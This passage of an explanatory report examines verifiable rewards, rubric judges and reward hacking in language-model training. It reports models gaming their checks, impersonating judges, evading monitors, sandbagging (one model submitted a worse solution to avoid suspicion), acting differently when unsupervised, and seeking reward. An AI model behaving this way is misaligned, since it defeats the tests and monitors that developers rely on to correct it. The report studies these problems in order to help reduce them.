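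Some developers also replace the sparse reward during training. According to Yang and colleagues, most current training pipelines, including the one for the open model Nemotron-3, first train a specialised teacher model for each subject. The main model then makes its own attempts while the teachers give it detailed feedback.

Developers of open models publish far more about such choices than developers of the leading closed models. When Oxford AIGI made its estimate, it relied on figures for the open model DeepSeek-R1 because the major laboratories didn't usually publish even the length of their training attempts. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 after an update. The pass@k experiments described above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how much of the largest models' progress comes from exploration during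 reinforcement learning and how much from the data and teachers that developers supplied.

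## Does automatic checking of answers solve the reward problem?

Much of the training described in the previous section relied on a program that marks each answer 1 or 0. *What is RLVR?*, an online reference book by Kyars, calls this method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and covers its use in mathematics, code, formal proofs and tasks with software tools. A reliable checking program removes most of the difficulty of writing a reward, but many important tasks have no such program, and models learn to exploit weak ones.

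### Why a check removes most of the guesswork

The designer of the delivery robot had to decide how many seconds of delay a spill was worth. A maths problem involves no such trade-off, because only the correctness of the answer counts. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is the share of correct answers, so the reward R and the task metric F in the reward design problem are the same number.

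Designers could always have written rewards like this, but on hard tasks an agent with no prior training almost never earns the 1, while a pretrained language model sometimes does.

Mathematics and code advanced first because they met both conditions. Base models had been trained on a great deal of both, and a program can check an answer in seconds. Speed matters because training can take so many attempts. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Beam, a model whose reinforcement learning took more than 100 million attempts. At one minute each, marking them would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work.

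The common kinds of check differ in how much they prove.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final answer with a known one | The answer is right | The reasoning, if the model guessed or made errors that cancelled out |
| Run the code on tests | The code works on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Run a formal proof through a proof checker | The proof establishes the theorem as written | The wording of the theorem, if it doesn't express what its author meant |

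Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the verifier tests it on ten lists. A function that returns stored results for those ten lists gets the full reward without sorting anything.

### What people still have to decide

Even when answers are checked automatically, someone has to choose the problems. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts at a problem if they all fail or all succeed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm called DAPO that filters out such groups. The choice of problems also affects what the model gets better at. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) found that most of a model's improvement on a maths competition came from questions it could already sometimes solve.

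Supplying enough problems takes a lot of work. Lambert estimates that current training of language model agents uses about a million environments, each of which needs a task and a way to score it. In specialised fields, specialists may have to write the tasks. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), a model for scientific work, was trained on research tasks written by physicists.

Developers also add terms to the reward for the length and format of an answer, so they must again decide how much to weigh one goal against another, which checking only for correctness had made unnecessary. DAPO, for example, adjusts the reward for answers that run too long. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.00002. Another 10,000 tokens of reasoning then subtract 0.2, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.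 A developer who wants the model to keep working on a hard proof may not agree with the tradeoff that these values imply.

Long tasks raise the credit assignment problem again. If an agent takes 40 good steps and then one bad one, the check returns 0, and GRPO makes all 41 steps less likely. Rewards for individual steps would help, but someone would have to decide what makes a step good.

### When the model has to search for its answer

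A model that searches for information has more to learn than one that only generates text. Lin and colleagues list the decisions it must make: whether to search, what query to enter, how to use the results in its reasoning, and which tools or sources to consult. Earlier systems followed instructions people wrote for each stage, or imitated examples of good searches. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategy, but checking the final answer gives it little information about any of these decisions.

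Suppose an agent is asked which of two film directors was born first. If it guesses without searching, it earns the reward half the time. If it finds the correct birth dates but then mixes up the names, it gets no reward, even though its searches were good.

A designer might therefore add 0.1 for every relevant page the agent finds, and subtract 0.05 for every search to discourage waste. If each search finds one relevant page, the agent gains 0.05 per search, so it gets as much reward for twenty unnecessary searches as for a correct answer. The designer could reward each page only once, or limit the number of searches, but would then be adjusting the reward by trial and error, like the experts who wrote rewards for driving.

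A report on the scientific evidence for a claim is even harder to check automatically, because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent trained to write such reports using a composite reward based on written criteria. Over 1,200 training steps, the reward rose steeply and levelled off near 80. The number of tool calls per task started at about 48, fell, rose, and fell again. The paper treats the steady rise in reward as a sign that the training worked, but it shows only that the agent became better at earning that reward.

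### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A list of written marking criteria is called a rubric. A language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. For a reply to a patient with a worrying symptom, a rubric might give 5 points for advising a visit to a doctor within a day, 3 for warning about a particular painkiller and 1 for plain language. The reward is then

(5c₁ + 3c₂ + c₃) / 9

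where each c is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 if not. A reply with the first and third features earns 6/9, or 0.67. Like a reward written as code, a rubric is easier to correct than a reward model fitted to people's preferences. But the weights are back, and a reply that also recommends a dangerous dose still earns 0.67 if no criterion mentions doses.

Rubrics can improve a model for a while, but in the *Rubric Dropout* experiment described earlier, the rubric score kept rising after a more trusted score began to fall.

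The judge is another weak point. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes two rewards that failed when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a model to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. One scored how concerning the auditor's findings were. The other was a score of 1 or 0 on test cases where the researchers had planted the bad behaviour and so knew the right answer. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to produce alarming findings artificially or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Checking against a known answer was not enough to prevent this, because an auditor can name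 the planted behaviour without having found evidence for it.

Rosu and Wang had more success when the judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one alone. They also made half of the training cases harmless, which kept false alarms rare. A small model trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward didn't target realism separately. This is good evidence that careful design can make a judge useful. But the researchers needed several attempts to find a good design, and they could recognize it partly because they had planted the answers.

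### How often do models exploit their checks?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

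Højmark and colleagues also studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On tests of whether a model would act on what its grader (the process that scores it) would reward, these versions looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. The paper also describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A single case doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but it does show that cheating can also produce a low score.

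Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can make the remaining cheating harder to find. Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts and the monitor catches 90. Training makes those 90 less likely, but the other 10 still earn the full reward, so the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Hu and colleagues tested a different approach, GRAFT. When the monitor detects a cheat, training can change only a separate set of the model's parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Deleting them could also remove cheats that the monitor had missed, presumably because those parameters also held related behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

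### Grid games with a hidden score

Cheating in the largest models is hard to study because outsiders can't retrain them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) instead uses small grid games adapted from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection. The model sees the grid as text and receives an observed reward. In some games, a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. The prompts explain the available actions but not the goal.

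In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a penalty tile. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly and showed no such gap between the two rewards. In Boat Race, training raised the observed reward of the two largest models to about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward of the two smallest models stayed near 0. The second-largest model reached a hidden reward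 of about 10 and an observed reward of 25 in two of three runs. The largest reached a hidden reward of about 25 and an observed reward of 40. The gap was therefore about 15 for both models, so the largest was probably better at reaching the goal but no less likely to take the shortcut.

The researchers attribute these results to exploration that ends too early. A beginner that acts at random tries many things before it settles. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so nearly all its attempts look alike from the start, and training strengthens what they have in common. Several standard remedies failed:

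- A version of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same state, and so assigns credit more finely, gave the same results.
- Telling the model to consider unexplored areas only delayed the shortcut.
- Showing it more of its own recent moves didn't help either.
- A small bonus for varied word choices had no effect in the games with a flawed reward, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

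In these two games, however, the main cause is probably the reward itself rather than early competence. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps in Boat Race without training, and its observed reward was 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Training would therefore barely favor laps, even in a model that had tried both. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut is the best route under the observed reward whenever the supervisor is away, so even perfect exploration would lead a model to take it.

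Island Navigation, a third game, is a clearer case of exploration cut short. The observed reward is what the designer wants, and the agent loses 1 point for every step until the episode ends. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering about, so training taught them to head for the water, like the agent that jumped into a pit to escape a step penalty. One run of the largest model learned to reach the real goal. In a fourth game, where the reward was also correct, training worked well at every model size.

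Stating the goal in words helped as well. When Çağatan and Zhao told the untrained model Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. The model still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48 without being told the goal.

Even a hidden score can mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on a game that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an object to collect.

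### Do models learn to pursue the reward itself?

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only a narrow habit, such as skipping any test that fails. More worryingly, it may have learned to work out what its grader will reward and to do that, whatever the task. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains that neither cheating nor reward-seeking implies the other, since a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores highest.

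This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same things. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
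2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to say that the grader and somebody else prefer different styles, because otherwise a model that adopts the grader's style might assume that users like it too.

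To test the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. The researchers also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat.

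In the o3 training run, the grader gap tended to grow from earlier to later versions across 14 sets of programming tasks, though the strength of the trend varied. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat.

In one test of honesty, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then can't finish the job without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
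|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the job didn't cause the 87%. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. It is reassuring that such a model can behave well so easily, but not that it does so because it expects a reward.

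These results come from one training run of a model without the safety training that developers add before release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, didn't find the effect when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This kind of training can therefore increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't always.

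### Why more varied training might matter

The measurements don't explain when reward-seeking should appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some of a model's traits spread during training. They checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

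Suppose a model learns from 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly across the kinds of task it trains on. With ten kinds of task, training can reinforce a trick that suits only one kind about 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it can reinforce each such trick only about ten times. In both cases, all 10,000 attempts can reinforce a strategy that works on every task, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could dominate even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same argument in words.

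Doing what the user intended also works in many environments, so variety alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking should win. Reward-seeking has an advantage where checks are wrong. If a grader misjudges 2% of tasks, a reward-seeker can earn more reward than an honest model on those tasks and the same on the rest. Better checks would shrink that advantage, but developers also want varied training because it makes models more generally useful. Measurements like those on o3 are needed to test whether the prediction holds for the largest models.

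### How far can better checks go?

Optimists can point out that checks are improving and that language models can help write them. A model can draft a hundred extra tests for a program, translate a theorem into a form a proof checker accepts, or propose criteria that a human expert would have missed. Judges that compare answers seem harder to fool than judges that score them one at a time. Vague-sounding goals may also be partly trainable. OpenAI reports that adding a small share of training on beneficial traits to its usual mixture improved a model's behaviour beyond those traits.

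This optimism is justified for tasks where a mistake in the check is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. For example, a model that finds a missing test for an empty list improves the reward for every later training run.

Automatic checking is a less convincing solution for goals such as driving considerately or giving good advice, where people disagree about the right answer or learn it only years later. More tests don't help if nobody can say what they should test for. A model that writes both an answer and the criteria for judging it may also overlook the same thing in both. OpenAI acknowledges that which values AI systems should have is a question for society as a whole, so even a successful method for training traits doesn't settle which traits to reward.
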